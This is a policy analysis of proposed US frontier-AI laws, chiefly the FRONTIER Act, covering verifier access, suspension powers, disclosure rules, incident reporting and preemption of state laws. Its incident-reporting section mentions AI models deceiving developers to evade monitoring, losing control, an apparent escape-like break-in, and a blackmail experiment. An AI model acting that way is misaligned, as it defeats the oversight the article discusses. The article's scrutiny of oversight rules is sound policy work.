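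This improves on a system where a company can hear an evaluator's concerns and release the model anyway. A regulator would know about the gap within hours, and the public would know within a month. But the bill doesn't require a developer to delay a release for any of this. It sets civil penalties for developers who refuse access, fail to report or mislead the department. It sets none simply for having inadequate protections, though later regulations could require corrective action. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, while a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. Embarrassment might influence such a company more than the fine.

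The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The basic test for a catastrophic risk in the Counsel Stack copy of SB 53 is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers. A verifier who found an imminent risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's other lead sponsor, the Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

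This would be a great deal fairer than the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, because an order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. (The June order relied on export controls, which the bill might leave alone.)

The weakness is that test results rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent. A verifier looking at Anthropic's ambiguous biology results, for example, could hardly have concluded that one was. The bill gives the government its strongest power in the clearest cases and much less in ambiguous ones, which include most of the important results so far. Anthropic's draft would make it even harder for the government to act, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

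Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A modest version would let officials limit who can use a model, or require a particular safeguard, when a verifier calls the company's response inadequate. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra's cyber abilities. Officials would also be more willing to use a milder power.

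Under the American AI Security Act, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model, along with information about its training and tests, before releasing it or making substantial changes. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But according to MeriTalk, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

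The deadline protects companies from an agency that is hostile to them or never makes up its mind. It also means an understaffed NSA would let models through by doing nothing. People might then assume the NSA had examined every model on the market, including those released because time ran out. The bill would be safer if it required the government to announce each missed deadline.

Developers can still set stricter rules for themselves, including rules that apply before a model's release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. A regulator could require such a check without designing the test.

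### What the public gets to read

Much false reassurance could come from statements that are individually true. The launch announcement for Claude Opus 5.5 put METR's name close to a record alignment score, although METR hadn't assessed alignment. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its transparency report on a model, but the ban doesn't mention launch announcements, which far more people read. Extending the ban to announcements would be simple and would address false reassurance more directly than most of the bill does. A rule could also require a company that names an outside evaluator in an announcement to state there what the evaluator examined and for how long.

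Evaluators can help by publishing their own reports, as SecureBio often does, partly so that readers don't see its findings out of context. Developers can read SecureBio's reports beforehand and point out confidential information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. The FRONTIER Act would allow wider redactions, such as those that protect trade secrets or the developer's safeguards, but the developer would have to describe and justify them. A state attorney general who suspected a developer of redacting too much could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

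More disclosure won't help much if readers can't interpret it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risk it addresses and which contexts the results apply to. These explanations would make it harder to present a result about AI research as a conclusion about safety in general.

Martino Lena wants developers to disclose their judgement calls as well. When OpenAI tested what Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have helped but declined. This overstates the model's ability if it refuses a task it couldn't have done. It was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an identical model. She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points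 where such choices arise and require every developer to explain its choice at each one. This wouldn't stop developers from choosing badly, but it would let outsiders compare their choices.

### Tests treated as certificates

Stricter testing rules could make the public more complacent. People who doubt a company's own tests may trust a government-licensed verifier, whose approval may mean less than it appears to.

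Under the FRONTIER Act, protections are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage (invented figures). The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. Most people told that a model has acceptable protections would not imagine a 1% chance of a disaster that large, though a cost-benefit test may still be a sensible way to make policy. The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who benefit.

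Governments' language can add to the confusion. People expect standards to come from expertise, deliberation and consensus. Abdu and Jacobs point out that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with evaluations central to its work.

Malhotra and colleagues found that crowding out is strongest when a whole industry takes part, so a licensing law that covers all the largest developers at once could cause some too. Such a law couldn't crowd out regulation altogether, because it is regulation, but it could weaken support for a stricter law later, particularly if every developer passes year after year. The later experiments suggest, however, that the public's reaction might be slight.

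An approval that can be withdrawn is less misleading than a permanent one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that concludes its earlier approval no longer holds, perhaps because the model has gained a new ability, would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. Officials could also order a new assessment after a serious incident. For the public to benefit, the withdrawal would need as much publicity as the approval, but companies rarely publicize bad news.

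Incident reporting is another check on misleading approvals, since a verifier can't easily explain away a real escape. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The bill excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, so Anthropic's blackmail experiment would not count as an incident, but the break-in at Hugging Face probably would.

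### One federal rule or several state ones

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so it presumably considers its own proposal strong enough.

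On paper, the exchange would improve safety at first. None of the three state laws is known to let officials issue emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, and the licensed verifiers would have better access than most evaluators get now. Developers would also have only one set of rules to follow, which might give their safety staff more time for safety work.

The exchange looks worse over time. Governor Newsom recommended in November that California require independent testing throughout a model's development, but the federal bill would probably block that requirement, along with New York's verification bill. In America, only states have passed laws on advanced models. If Congress took over the subject and didn't return to it for ten years, the strictest law available would be one written for the models of 2026.

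The bill could also leave a gap at the start. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if that licence came as soon as the rules were finished, the first assessment might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. Congress could keep state duties in force until the federal ones begin. It could also set a national minimum and let states exceed it, but the companies asking for a federal law would then lose much of what they want from it.
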